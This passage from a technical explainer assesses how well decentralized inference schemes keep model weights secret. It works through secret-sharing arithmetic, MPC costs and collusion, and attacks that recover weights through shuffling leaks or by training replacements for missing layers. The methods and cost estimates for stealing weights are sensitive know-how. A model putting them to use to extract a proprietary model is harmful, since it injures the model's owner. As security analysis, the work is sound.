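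Belikov and Fedotov also attacked their own scheme. When the decoy rows in the batch were weak, standard signal-separation methods recovered some hidden states almost exactly, despite the mixing. Those methods failed when 5 percent of the rows were random decoys, each ten times as large as a typical hidden state. Belikov and Fedotov also trained a model to detect which texts were in a batch, which is easier than reading them. With weak decoys, the model assigned 82 percent of its probability to the right texts, compared with 6 percent by chance. Much stronger decoys greatly reduced that share. These results are encouraging, but they come from the designers' own attacks and do not prove that the scheme is secure.

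### Giving each operator only some of the tokens

*Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) divides the prompt instead of the model. Each main machine handles only some of the tokens, and additional machines compute the attention between groups of tokens. An operator who sees the hidden states of tokens 3, 5 and 10 has to guess several tokens at once to fill the gaps. With a vocabulary of V entries, the search takes up to V³ + V² + V⁵ runs, or about 10²⁷ for Gemma. The widest gap accounts for almost all of these runs, and the team thinks a gap of three positions is probably enough protection in practice.

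That estimate may be optimistic because it assumes the attacker tries every combination. The original attack tried likely words first and needed only about 100 guesses per token. The operators of the main machines can also look up their own tokens, because these enter the first layer as ordinary embeddings from a public table. Recovering two unknown tokens between known ones might then take roughly 10,000 runs instead of tens of billions. The team does report that Cascade resisted trained decoders.

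Thomas and colleagues found Cascade up to 100 times faster than cryptographic secret sharing, with less than 1/150 of the communication. It is still a poor fit for a network of strangers. Every layer requires a trip to the attention machines and back, which takes 8 seconds per token for an 80-layer model at 50 milliseconds each way. Each main machine also runs its tokens through every layer, so it needs all the weights, and the model can't be kept secret from the machine's operator. If one party runs several of the machines, it can combine their tokens to fill the gaps in what each machine sees.

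## How does cutting a model into layers differ from secret sharing?

Cutting a model into layers gives each operator the real, working weights of the layers it holds. Secret sharing, the cryptographic method that Thomas and colleagues compared with Cascade, instead gives each operator a random number in place of every weight, and an operator learns nothing about the weights until enough operators combine their shares. This protects a model far better than cutting it into layers does, but the operators have to do all their arithmetic on the random numbers, which can take minutes per token.

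### Turning a weight into random numbers

Suppose a model's weights are whole numbers from 0 to 100 and all arithmetic is modulo 101, so counting starts again at 0 after 100. The owner wants two operators to hold the weight 7 together without either knowing it. In additive secret sharing, the owner picks a random number, say 58, as the first operator's share. The second operator's share must bring the total to 7, so it is 50, because 58 + 50 = 108 and 108 − 101 = 7.

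The first operator can't rule out any weight. If the weight were 0, the other share would be 43. If it were 1, the other share would be 44, and so on up to a weight of 100 and a share of 42. Each possible weight fits exactly one value of the missing share, and the 58 gives no reason to prefer one weight over another. The second operator learns just as little from the 50. With ten operators, the owner picks nine random numbers and calculates the tenth, and any nine shares together still fit every possible weight.

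Additive sharing works poorly with volunteers, because losing one share makes the weight unrecoverable. Shamir secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, lets the owner set a threshold t below the number of operators, so that any t of them can recover the secret. The owner chooses a random polynomial of degree at most t − 1 whose value at 0 is the secret, and gives each operator its value at a different point. With a threshold of 2, the polynomial is a straight line. For a weight of 7, the owner might draw f(z) = 7 + 30z, again modulo 101, which gives three operators the shares 37, 67 and 97. The first and third operators can calculate the slope, (97 − 37) / 2 = 30, and subtract it from 37 to get the weight, f(0) = 7. The first operator alone can't narrow down the weight, because for every possible weight, exactly one line has that value at 0 and passes through the operator's point.

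Both schemes guarantee that any set of shares smaller than the threshold is statistically independent of the secret w, so P(w = v | shares) = P(w = v) for every possible value v. In additive sharing, the threshold is the total number of operators. An attacker who is even one share short learns nothing about w from the shares, even with unlimited computing power.

### Readable pieces and random ones

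Layer splitting has no such threshold. In the ten-way split of Llama 3 70B, each operator has 6.8 billion exact weights, which they can inspect, run on inputs of their choice or compare with a public model. An attacker with two stages has twice as many weights, and one with nine has nearly the whole model. If the owner had instead split every weight into ten additive shares, nine colluding operators would learn nothing about the weights from their shares.

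In matrix splitting, each operator can read its slice of the weights, even though the operators' partial results add up to the right answer, as in additive sharing. The title *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim, 2024) can also mislead, because it borrows the name of a cryptographic technique for a scheme that gives each server whole readable layers.

The drawback of random shares is that they don't shrink as operators join, because each operator needs one share of every weight in the model. The weights are fractions, so the software first turns them into whole numbers. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which multiplies each fraction by a large power of two and rounds the result. Each share can then be any value that fits in, typically, 64 bits, or 8 bytes.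 Llama 3 70B has 70.6 billion weights, so one operator's shares take up about 565 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the original model. With ten operators, each would store 565 gigabytes under secret sharing but only about 14 in a layer split.

Better engineering can't remove this storage overhead while keeping secrecy perfect. If the missing share could take only ten values, whoever held the other shares could narrow the weight down to ten candidates. Packed secret sharing saves space by hiding several numbers in one polynomial, but for a given number of operators, the scheme withstands fewer colluders as the owner packs more numbers together. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) applies it to groups of 11 to 63 parties.

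### Multiplying numbers that nobody can see

Secure multiparty computation methods let several parties compute a result from hidden inputs without revealing those inputs to one another. With secret sharing, the user splits the numbers that represent the prompt into shares, just as the weights are split, and the operators work on shares from start to finish. They don't have to put the weights back together, which would end the secrecy with the first request.

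Suppose one of the user's numbers is x = 5, with shares 31 and 75. To add it to the weight w = 7, each operator adds its share of x to its share of w, without communicating with the other. The first gets 58 + 31 = 89, and the second gets 50 + 75 = 125, which is 24 modulo 101. Adding these results gives 89 + 24 = 113, which is 12 modulo 101, the sum of 5 and 7.

Multiplication is harder, because (58 + 50) × (31 + 75) contains terms such as 58 × 75, whose two factors belong to different operators. The standard solution, which Donald Beaver introduced in 1991, uses a random triple a, b and c, where c = a × b. A helper called a dealer, or the operators themselves, makes the triple in a preparatory protocol and shares it out. In this example, a = 12, b = 20 and c = 38, because 12 × 20 = 240 and 240 − 202 = 38.

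| | w | x | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret value | 7 | 5 | 12 | 20 | 38 |
| First operator's share | 58 | 31 | 40 | 90 | 17 |
| Second operator's share | 50 | 75 | 73 | 31 | 21 |

The operators then multiply w by x as follows:

1. Each subtracts its share of a from its share of w and sends the other the result. The first sends 18 and the second sends 78, so both learn d = w − a = 96.
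2. They do the same with x and b. The first sends 42 and the second sends 44, so both learn e = x − b = 86.
3. Each computes (its share of c) + d × (its share of b) + e × (its share of a). The first operator also adds d × e. The results are 52 and 84.
4. These are shares of the product: 52 + 84 = 136, which is 35 modulo 101, and 7 × 5 = 35.

The method works because w × x = (a + d) × (b + e) = c + d × b + e × a + d × e. Neither operator can learn anything about w from d = 96, because a is random and unknown to both, so 96 fits every possible w. In a real run, the operators would keep 52 and 84 as inputs to the next step instead of adding them, and only the user would receive both shares of the final result.

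The operators can use each random number only once. If they used a = 12 to hide a second weight, the difference between the two published numbers would equal the difference between the two weights. Large models therefore need many random numbers prepared in advance. The same method works for whole matrices, so the operators can multiply a hidden state by a weight matrix in one exchange instead of one per weight.

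### Why softmax and activation functions cost most

Additions and multiplications cover a transformer's matrix work, but it also needs nonlinear steps: the activation function in the feed-forward network, the softmax that turns attention scores into proportions, and the normalisation of hidden states. Even the simplest activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is hard to compute on shares. If 0 to 50 stand for themselves and 51 to 100 stand for −50 to −1, the first operator's share of 58 represents a negative number and the second's share of 50 represents a positive one, while the weight they share is 7 (58 + 50 modulo 101). If each operator applied the function to its own share, they would get 0 and 50, which add up to 50 instead of 7. To find the sign of the total, they have to work through its binary digits jointly, exchanging messages again at each stage.

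Softmax needs exponentials and a division, and normalisation needs a square root. One remedy is to replace these functions with polynomials, which use only additions and multiplications. The 2023 system MPCFormer replaced the activation function GeLU with a quadratic. *Privacy Challenges in the Age of Open Weights Large Language Models*, a post by the crypto company Ritual, says that the quadratic's poor fit made the model significantly worse.

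Another remedy is a lookup table. *A New Wave of Privacy-Preserving Large Language Models* (2024), from Nillion, a company that builds a network for computing on hidden data, works through an example with GeLU. A dealer gives two parties shares of a random number r and of a list with a 1 at position r and zeros elsewhere. For a hidden input x, the parties publish x − r and rotate a public table of GeLU values by that amount. Each party then multiplies the table, entry by entry, by its share of the list and adds up the results. This gives each a share of the right table entry without revealing which entry it was. Nillion's small table gives −0.17 for GeLU(−1), whose true value is −0.1587. A larger table would be more accurate but would take more computation and communication.

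The fastest systems use function secret sharing. The dealer splits a function, such as "is this number below 20?", into two keys. Each operator applies its key to a masked version of the input and gets a share of the answer without exchanging further messages. The keys are large, though, and work only once. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) cut their size by 20 to 24 percent and ran 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA, the best earlier system of this type, on BERT and GPT-style models.

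Li and colleagues report that a matrix step typically takes two rounds of communication and a nonlinear step takes dozens. They cite earlier measurements in which the nonlinear steps caused 75 to 90 percent of the total delay. If each of 80 layers has four nonlinear steps and each step takes 20 rounds, one token needs 6,400 rounds. Over the internet, at 50 milliseconds per round, communication alone would take more than five minutes, compared with 0.55 seconds for the ten-way layer split.

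### Sharing the prompt, the weights or both

Many systems that use secret sharing share only the prompt. This is much cheaper when the weights are public, because each operator can multiply its share of a hidden state by a readable weight matrix without contacting anyone. Ma and colleagues assume public weights unless they state otherwise. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, hide prompts from two servers that may cheat but don't collude, with models of up to 70 billion weights. *Maverick* (2026), which hides prompts by a different method, runs Llama 4, an open-weight model that takes up about 400 gigabytes. These results are good news for users of public models, but they don't bear on whether strangers could host a secret one. (Nesa's HSS-EE, which protects users' embeddings, also goes by the name of secret sharing.)

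An owner could instead secret-share only the weights and let the operators read the prompt, but this would save very little work. After the first multiplication by a secret weight matrix, the hidden states are shares too. The operators can't safely reveal them, because with enough matching inputs and outputs they could solve for the weights, just as the last operator in a layer split can solve for the output matrix. Hiding the weights therefore requires hiding nearly all the intermediate results, and the operators have to compute the nonlinear steps on shares.

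When the model's owner and the user both split their data into secret shares, no operator can read the model or the input. Nillion gives the example of one company with a secret model for finding security flaws and another with secret code to check. Each company splits its secret into two shares, keeps one and sends the second to the other company. They run the model jointly, and only the owner of the code sees the result.

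A decentralized network also needs a stronger form of model privacy than many private inference systems provide, because it has to hide the weights from the machines that run them. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) audited 62 systems and classed 49 as protecting both the input and the model, but it defines model privacy as hiding the server's weights from the client. In many of these systems, the server belongs to the model's owner and holds the weights in readable form. *PermLLM*, for example, has two main parties, the model provider and the user.

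Even with full secret sharing, operators have to know the model's architecture to run the protocol, and a customer can still collect prompts and replies to train an imitation.

### What it costs to keep the weights secret

According to Das and colleagues, the largest ordinary model to run under full cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion weights in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024. Comparable systems from 2025 and 2026 stayed at 7 to 8 billion. Among the newer systems, CryptoMoE ran a mixture-of-experts model with 16.4 billion weights, about 2.8 billion of them active for each token, and FLUTE reached 70 billion by encrypting only part of the computation.

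The table gives the measurements that Das and colleagues chose to represent the main methods, and their projections for a model of 70 billion weights. It still includes SIGMA, from 2024, and PUMA, from 2023, because later work hasn't clearly replaced them.

| System and parties | Weights | Measured time per token | Measured traffic per token | Projected for 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
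| SIGMA: two parties and a dealer, graphics cards | 7–13 billion | 23–38 seconds, without preparation | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys per query | 115 seconds, 58 GB, plus 1.4 TB of keys |
| PUMA: three servers, local network at 20 gigabits per second | 7 billion | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB | 27 minutes, 21 GB |
| BumbleBee (2025): two parties, ordinary processors | 7 billion | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB | 2.3 hours, 18 GB |
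| NEXUS (2025): one server, encrypted input, four data-centre cards | 7–8 billion | 52 seconds in a batch of 32 queries, about 28 minutes for one | Not listed | 7.6 minutes in a batch, about 4 hours for one |

PUMA comes closest to what a decentralized network would need, because the owner splits the weights into secret shares held by three servers, none of which can read the model. At PUMA's measured speed, a 200-token reply from a 7-billion-weight model would take about nine hours. BumbleBee and NEXUS protect the weights only from the customer. BumbleBee combines multiparty computation with homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted numbers, and NEXUS uses homomorphic encryption alone.

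SIGMA's times exclude preparation, though they look the best. At 9.4 gigabits per second, the network speed Das and colleagues assume in their projection, sending the 419 gigabytes of keys for a 38-second computation would take about six minutes. Sending the 1.4 terabytes of keys for a model with 70 billion weights would take about 20 minutes.

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs and found only one whose published results were directly comparable. Figures for a single system can also disagree. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts BumbleBee at about 8 minutes per token, but the 832-second figure is nearly 14 minutes. The projections are rougher still, because they are for a model with 70 billion weights, more than five times the size of the largest model measured. But an error of a few times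 in either direction would hardly matter, because Das and colleagues put the slowdown at three to five orders of magnitude relative to running the model unprotected.

For volunteers, traffic may be a worse obstacle than computing time. Sending the projected 18 to 58 gigabytes per token over a home connection at 100 megabits per second would take 24 to 77 minutes, however fast the processors were. The ten-way layer split sends about 180 kilobytes per token in total, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the low estimate.

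All four systems also assume "semi-honest" (honest but curious) parties. Of the 62 systems in the audit, 55 make this assumption and only four are designed for parties that cheat. Strangers who join a network for payment can't be relied on to follow instructions, and protecting against cheating adds substantial overhead.

### Nillion's Fission

*Fission* (Ugurbil, Mouris and colleagues, 2025), a system developed at Nillion, is designed to avoid the most resource-intensive part of the computation by using two groups of machines. The first group, the multiparty computation nodes, does the matrix work on shares. For each nonlinear step, these nodes shuffle the numbers and reveal parts of the shuffled result to the second group, the evaluators. The evaluators apply the nonlinear function to readable numbers and return the answers as shares, which the first group puts back in order.

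A single node in the first group therefore sees only shares of the prompt and hidden states. If the owner has secret-shared the weights too, as Nillion planned for an earlier service called AIVM, the node can't read those either. An evaluator gets no weights, but it sees some of the real intermediate values, out of order. The strict guarantee of secret sharing doesn't cover those values.

In return, Fission ran 3 to 8 times as fast as CrypTen, a multiparty computation framework from Meta. The tests used 256-token inputs and models of up to about 1.3 billion weights. The gain is useful but small compared with a slowdown of at least a thousandfold.

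Shuffling has failed to protect weights in related systems where the customer, not a separate evaluator, receives the shuffled values. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, attacked one such system, SAFHIRE, by sending an input of all zeros and then inputs with a single 1 in each position. Each reply contained the shuffled values of one column of a weight matrix (plus any constant the layer adds), and sorting them produced the same list regardless of the shuffle. With 5,712 queries, they recovered the sorted values of every column in a small image model without error. The attack doesn't recover the original order within each column, but the sorted values are enough to identify the model and recognise fine-tuned copies of it.

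Li and colleagues went further and recovered working weights. They sent a language model inputs that produced almost identical hidden states, matched the shuffled numbers by closeness, and solved linear equations for the weights. The recovered weights had their rows and columns in a different order from the originals but performed the same calculation. For two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, the queries cost about a dollar.

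Kim and Lee say their attack does not cover Fission, because Fission's customers never see the shuffled values. That protection depends on customers not also running evaluators. In a permissionless network, one party could do both, which would bring it much closer to the position of Li and colleagues' attacker. The attack would be harder because each evaluator receives only parts of the shuffled results, so the attacker might need to run several evaluators.

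### When the parties collude

Even perfect secret sharing fails once enough operators collude to reach the threshold. In the modulo-101 example, the two operators can recover the secret by adding 58 and 50. Any two of PUMA's three servers could rebuild the whole model. In SIGMA, a dealer colluding with one of the two parties can remove the masks and read the numbers they hide. Ritual, which announced a partnership with Nillion to run models this way, concedes that collusion could reconstruct the model. *Beyond Latency* (2026) notes that it's hard to guarantee the parties are separate when a single provider controls all the servers. A Sybil attacker can create the same situation in a network that looks decentralized.

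An owner can rule out this kind of theft by using additive sharing and keeping one share, as the model's owner does in Nillion's two-company example. But the owner then has to store 565 gigabytes for a model like Llama 3 70B and take part in every multiplication. With that much hardware, it could run the readable 141-gigabyte model itself, without untrusted operators.

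## How much of a model can be rebuilt when some layers are missing?

An attacker who is missing only a few late layers can often rebuild most of the model. When a model is split by layer, the remaining shards are still usable without the missing one, unlike secret shares, so the attacker can train a substitute for it. Such attacks have worked well on late layers but failed on the first few. The attackers in the failed tests trained only briefly, so those failures are weak evidence that a determined attacker would also fail.

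### Filling the gap by training

A completion attack trains replacements for the missing parts of a model around the parts the attacker already has. Suppose Llama 3 70B were secret, ten operators held eight layers each, and an attacker had every stage except stage 4 (layers 25 to 32). The attack would run as follows:

1. Put the nine known stages in order and keep their weights.
2. Insert eight untrained layers in the gap. Their shape is no mystery, because all 80 layers have the same dimensions.
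3. Collect examples of what the real model does.
4. Adjust the new layers in small steps until the rebuilt model does the same.

Any customer can collect examples by sending prompts and recording the replies. To learn from a reply, the attacker has to run the whole rebuilt model, compare its output with the real one, and trace the error back through layers 80 to 33 to work out how to change layers 25 to 32. An attacker who has recorded the hidden states entering and leaving stage 4 can instead train those eight layers on their own, which takes about a tenth of the computation and provides far more information per token.

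The new weights can differ from the originals, because many different sets of weights compute nearly the same function and a thief who wants to use the model only needs similar answers.

### Measuring how well the copy works

The most detailed tests come from Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Archilles’ Heel in Semi-open LLMs*. They had a different business in mind, a vendor that gives customers most of a model to adapt and keeps a few layers secret. They first called their method for choosing the secret layers SCARA, and later SOLID. Their attacker is in the same position as an operator who has collected nearly all the shards, and always starts with random weights in the missing layers. It then trains in one of three ways:

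- **FT-all** trains the whole model on the real model's answers, including the layers the attacker already has.
- **FT-closed** trains only the missing layers and leaves the rest alone.
- **SEM** trains the missing layers to reproduce their own recorded outputs.

Huang and colleagues score the result with a distillation ratio:

R = (average score of the rebuilt model) / (average score of the original)

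A ratio of 100 percent means the copy does as well as the original on the test. A useless copy can still score above zero because many of the tests are multiple choice. On PIQA, which offers two answers per question, the original Llama 2 70B scores 80.7 percent and blind guessing scores 50 percent, so a copy that only guesses gets a ratio of about 62 percent. The average ratio was 22.8 percent when the attacker had none of the layers and trained all of them from scratch, so a copy with an average near that level has recovered essentially nothing.

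### Late layers and early layers

The researchers ran the main tests on five open-weight models with 1.3 to 70 billion weights, pretending that some layers were secret. The basic attack used about 51,000 examples, half everyday instructions and half exam-style questions. The researchers tested the copies on sixteen benchmarks. The table shows the ratios for Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, when the attacker trained only the missing layers.

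| Ability | Last layer missing | First two layers missing | All layers missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 98.7% | 47.1% | 47.8% |
| General ability | 95.0% | 18.7% | 18.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 69.3% | 21.6% | 21.2% |
| Code and mathematics | 65.9% | 0.03% | 0.08% |
| World knowledge | 58.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 78.1% | 22.6% | 22.8% |

With the last layer missing, the attacker's copy kept nearly all of the original's reasoning and general ability, but lost a third or more of its knowledge and its coding and mathematical ability. The copy was no better than a model trained from scratch on the same few examples when the first two layers were missing, even though the attacker had the other 97.5 percent of the layers. The training method made almost no difference. With the last layer missing, FT-all averaged 77.9 percent and SEM averaged 77.4 percent.

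The difference between the table's one-layer and two-layer columns isn't explained by the number of layers missing. In a separate test on the same model, the average was 74.9 percent with the last two layers missing and 21.7 percent with the first two missing. Even with only the last two missing, a thief's copy was much worse than the original at some tasks. It scored 27.8 percent on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 53.2 percent for the original.

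Huang and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, with a single layer missing at different positions. The ratio stayed near its floor (31 percent by the averaging method they used here) at every position they tried in the first 15 layers. It then rose steadily, to 37 percent at the 17th layer, 51 percent at the 21st, 69 percent at the 25th and 86 percent at the 31st.

The change comes at a different point in other models. In Mistral 7B, which also has 32 layers, the ratio stayed low until about the 25th layer. In Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion weights, only the first two layers were hard to replace, and the ratio was already 56 percent when the third and fourth were missing. In OPT-350M, the smallest model tested, the middle layers were the hardest to replace. An owner therefore can't assume that the first half of a model is always the harder half to replace.

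The result also depends on how much of a layer is missing. In Llama 2 7B, the attacker's copy reached 85 percent when only the matrix that computes the first layer's keys was missing, 56 percent when all four of that layer's attention matrices were missing, and 29 percent when the whole layer was missing.

### Why the early gaps stayed open

Huang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the pattern. It describes an infinitely deep network whose layers contain only attention, with no feed-forward networks. Each layer adds to every token's hidden state a weighted average of all the tokens' hidden states. Averaging over and over makes the tokens more alike. According to the theorem, there is a transition point at a fraction α* of the network's depth:

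α* = log₂(2 / (1 + β))

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how much of the difference between tokens can survive one round of averaging. If the missing layer comes before the transition point, almost any imperfect replacement gives all tokens the same hidden state in the output, so the copy is useless. If the layer comes later, there are networks and inputs for which this doesn't happen.

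The theorem is poor support for the experiments. Real models have a few dozen layers, and most of their weights are in the feed-forward networks that the theorem leaves out. The proof also has a problem within the idealised network. It relies on every layer doubling the part that all tokens share, whatever the layer's weights are, while the differences between tokens grow by a factor of less than two. An intact network of this kind would therefore also end up with identical tokens for almost any input, so the collapse can't be the result of a bad replacement layer.

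The same experiments suggest a simpler explanation. The attacks succeeded where the random layers did little damage to begin with, and failed where they ruined the model and training had to repair everything. For each gap, the team measured the model's prediction error after inserting the random layers but before training. In Llama 2 7B, an untrained first layer gave an error of 11.1, about the same as a model with every layer untrained (11.2) and slightly worse than picking tokens at random (10.4). An untrained 31st layer gave only 3.1. Across the gaps, the correlation between this starting error and the final distillation ratio was −0.98.

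The training was very short for rebuilding missing layers. Two layers of Llama 2 70B contain about 1.7 billion weights. The attack went through 51,000 examples three times, at up to 512 tokens each, for a total of at most 78 million tokens, or one for every 22 missing weights. Meta trained the original model on 2 trillion tokens. FT-all and FT-closed also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.00002, which suits fine-tuning a trained model better than training one from scratch.

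Two of the results suggest that early layers are hard to replace for other reasons as well. Increasing the number of examples from 51,000 to 500,000 raised the ratio for Llama 2 7B from 25.3 to only 25.8 percent when the first layer was missing, but from 86.5 to 96.9 percent when the last layer was missing. SEM, which used a higher learning rate and went through its data 30 times, also failed on the first two layers of Llama 2 70B, with a ratio of 22.4 percent. That attacker had exact inputs and outputs for the missing layers, as would a party that runs the stages on both sides of a missing one, but it trained on fewer than half as many tokens as there were missing weights. When the ratio stays at the floor throughout, it can't be used to estimate how much more training would raise it.

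A better starting point might also help an attacker rebuild missing layers. *All is Not Lost* (2025) introduces CheckFree, a method for recovering when volunteers' machines fail while a network is training a model by layer splitting. CheckFree restarts a lost stage from a weighted average of the weights in the two neighbouring stages, then continues training. An attacker who holds both neighbours could do the same. Plain averaging works badly for the first and last stages, which fits the idea that the first layers do something special. A variant called CheckFree+ trains the neighbours of these end stages to imitate them, so that a copy of the neighbour can replace a lost stage. A network that used CheckFree+ would give the neighbouring operators a good substitute for the first stage.

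### Gaps spread across every layer

In a matrix split, an attacker who lacks one operator's shard is missing a slice of every layer rather than whole layers. Two experiments come close to this case, but their results support opposite conclusions.

*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) presents TaylorMLP, which lets people run a model without seeing some of its original weights. In Llama 3 8B, it conceals about 70 percent of one of the three feed-forward matrices in each of the 32 layers, or 1.31 billion weights in all. To test whether an attacker could relearn these weights, the team reset them to random values and trained them on the original model's output probabilities. The attempt failed, producing a copy with a perplexity of 256.62 on Wikipedia text, compared with 12.72 for the original. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 12.72 is equivalent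 to choosing at random among about 13 tokens.) When asked to fill in some missing words, the copy kept repeating "addCriterion".

But this attacker trained on only 35,600 web documents, once each, in batches of 64. The 1.31 billion random weights were therefore updated only about 560 times, with a learning rate of 0.00001. In another of the team's tests, an attacker fine-tuned Mistral 7B on exam questions with four possible answers, and the model got 12 percent right, about half of what guessing would give. These attacks look too weak to show that missing layers like these are hard to rebuild.

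*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer attempt. The team, at Apple, wanted to stop people from adapting published models. Its method replaces every feed-forward network with a long chain of thin layers that gives nearly the same results but is expensive to train further. The team then tried to undo this "weight locking", as an attacker might, on Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model with 0.6 billion weights. It kept the attention weights and embeddings, replaced each locked part with an ordinary feed-forward network with random weights, and trained these networks in two phases. First, each network learned separately to reproduce the outputs of the locked part it replaced. Then all of them were trained together to match the full model's output probabilities.

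Feed-forward networks hold nearly half of this model's weights, and the attack recovered most of their function. Of the runs in the best quality range, the one that used the least compute took 50,000 steps of the first phase and 300,000 of the second. Longer runs used only the second phase. The copy trained on the kind of web text the team had used for locking reached a perplexity of 15.2, compared with about 14.9 for the original. Copies trained on other web text reached 15.7 and 16.05. All three were still improving when the runs ended.

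Sakamoto and colleagues treat the computation an attack requires as a point in favour of locking. The least demanding of these runs needed slightly more computation than the locking had, and about a fifth of what a common rule of thumb recommends for training a model of this size from scratch. For a secret model, comparing the attack with that rule overstates the protection. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, far more than the rule recommends, so the attack used well under a thousandth of the computation of the real training run.

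The locking procedure trains new parts on the recorded inputs and outputs of the parts they replace, so it also shows how small errors add up. After the new parts had been trained only separately, perplexity rose from 14.9 to 21.8 on familiar web text and from 21.5 to 182 on Wikipedia text. Training them together then lowered these figures to 14.9 and 23.4. An attacker with several gaps to fill would therefore probably need to finish by training the rebuilt model as a whole, which requires the full model's answers in addition to recordings from inside the network.

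The main limitation is that the missing parts were feed-forward networks, which handle each token separately, and the attacker kept all the attention weights. A missing stage in a layer split includes attention, and nobody outside the stage sees the hidden states between its layers. The team didn't test the recovery of only some layers either.

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated attackers who work out the weights of image-recognition models from a chip's power consumption. Each layer is harder to recover than the last, so an attacker may get only the early ones. The team kept the recovered layers, reset the later ones and trained them on labelled pictures. The more layers the attacker had recovered, the fewer pictures it took to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original model's accuracy. The largest model had 11 million weights, and the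 simulation left out the noise of real measurements. Still, the results match the pattern in language models, where early layers are a useful base for rebuilding late ones.

### Layers a model can do without

A late gap is easy to fill partly because there is little to fill. *QTALE* (2026) explains why neighbouring layers often produce very similar hidden states. A layer doesn't replace its input but adds something to it:

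xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

Here xₗ is the hidden state that enters layer l, and fₗ is what the layer computes. If fₗ(xₗ) is small, leaving the layer out changes little. Developers remove such layers to make models smaller and faster. According to *QTALE*, accuracy usually drops sharply once they remove more than about 20 percent of the layers.

These pruning methods mostly remove late layers. *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* (2025) removes layers 21 to 29 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B but keeps the last ones. In tests for *TELL-TALE* (2025), removing selected layers could raise accuracy on some tasks, and answers read from an intermediate layer were often more accurate than those from the last layer.

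The high distillation ratios may therefore overstate how much of a missing layer the attacker has recovered. When a copy scores 80 percent with a late layer missing, much of that score comes from the layers the attacker already had. A fair baseline would be the same model with the layer left out.

An attacker can patch a gap with existing methods from research on making models smaller. *SHIFT-LLM* (2026) describes several, including LLM-Streamline, which trains one small module to replace a run of removed layers, and ReplaceMe, which calculates a single linear transformation from a small sample of text, without training. *Ghosted Layers* (2026) also repairs models without training, by realigning their hidden states. On Llama 3 8B with some layers removed, its repair gave an average perplexity of 28 across three sets of text, compared with about 220 for an earlier method.

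The people who use these methods own the whole model, but an operator who runs the layers on both sides of a gap also has the recordings needed to apply the methods.

### Which gaps a network attacker could fill

In the ten-way split of Llama 3 70B, stages 8 and 9 are probably the easiest to do without. If the pattern from Llama 2 7B carries over, the least important layers of an 80-layer model run from about 53 to 74, which includes all of both stages. One stage is 10 percent of the layers, well within the range that developers remove. An attacker who held the other nine stages could skip the missing one, or replace it with a linear transformation calculated from a short recording, and have a usable but weaker model almost at once. Further training on the real model's answers would improve it.

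A close match for a whole stage would take much more data. In the good run on Qwen3-0.6B that needed the least training, each feed-forward network trained on about 205 million tokens in the first phase, or 22 for every weight. A stage of Llama 3 70B has 6.8 billion weights, so at the same rate an attacker would need about 150 billion tokens. At 30 tokens per second, one conversation would take about 158 years to supply them, but a busy network with a thousand simultaneous conversations would take about two months. Prompts would shorten this, because a network processes prompt tokens much faster than it generates new ones. Training would need about 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, roughly a thousandth of what it takes to train the whole model on 15 trillion tokens. This is a long extrapolation from small networks without attention and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but it suggests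 that the supply of recordings would limit an attacker more than computing power would.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the first stage is the hardest single stage to replace. Its inputs and outputs are also among the easiest to record, because the operator of stage 2 receives the outputs and can send its own prompts as a customer. It is unknown whether enough recordings would make up for the difficulty of replacing the stage. Keeping the first few layers on the owner's machines is still a sensible precaution for a secret model, since it costs little and every published attack on those layers has to start from a badly broken model.

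Rebuilding several missing stages is harder than rebuilding one, but may still be possible. An attacker who holds every odd-numbered stage can train substitutes for stages 2, 4, 6 and 8 separately, and one for stage 10 from the model's answers. The substitutes' errors would add up, as they did in the locking experiment, and the attacker would need joint training to remove them, with half the model to relearn. An attacker with a single stage would do much worse. When Huang and colleagues gave the attacker only the first six layers of Llama 2 70B and added some noise to the model's outputs, the ratio was 21.8 percent, no better than for an attacker with no layers.

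A missing expert should be among the easiest gaps to fill. If one of the 256 expert operators for DeepSeek-V3 is missing, the attacker lacks only 0.4 percent of the weights. The simplest remedy is to have the router choose among the other 255 experts in each layer, which affects about 3 percent of tokens per layer. To relearn an expert properly, the attacker could use the inputs and outputs that pass through the coordinator. Each expert is a plain feed-forward network of 44 million weights, the kind of part that Sakamoto and colleagues relearned. At 22 tokens per weight, relearning one would take about a billion tokens routed to it, or 31 billion tokens of traffic in total. The attacker would be far worse off without the coordinator's small share, which includes the attention weights of every layer.

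The figures for experts come only from arithmetic, because every language model in these experiments is dense, with no experts. The largest, Llama 2 70B, dates from 2023 and is about a tenth the size of DeepSeek-V3. The benchmarks consist mostly of short questions, and the copies lost most on knowledge, mathematics and code. The experiments did not test whether a patched model could still complete an hours-long programming task, where one early mistake can ruin the later work. For a thief who wants a leading model for that kind of work, 95 percent on multiple-choice questions may not be enough.

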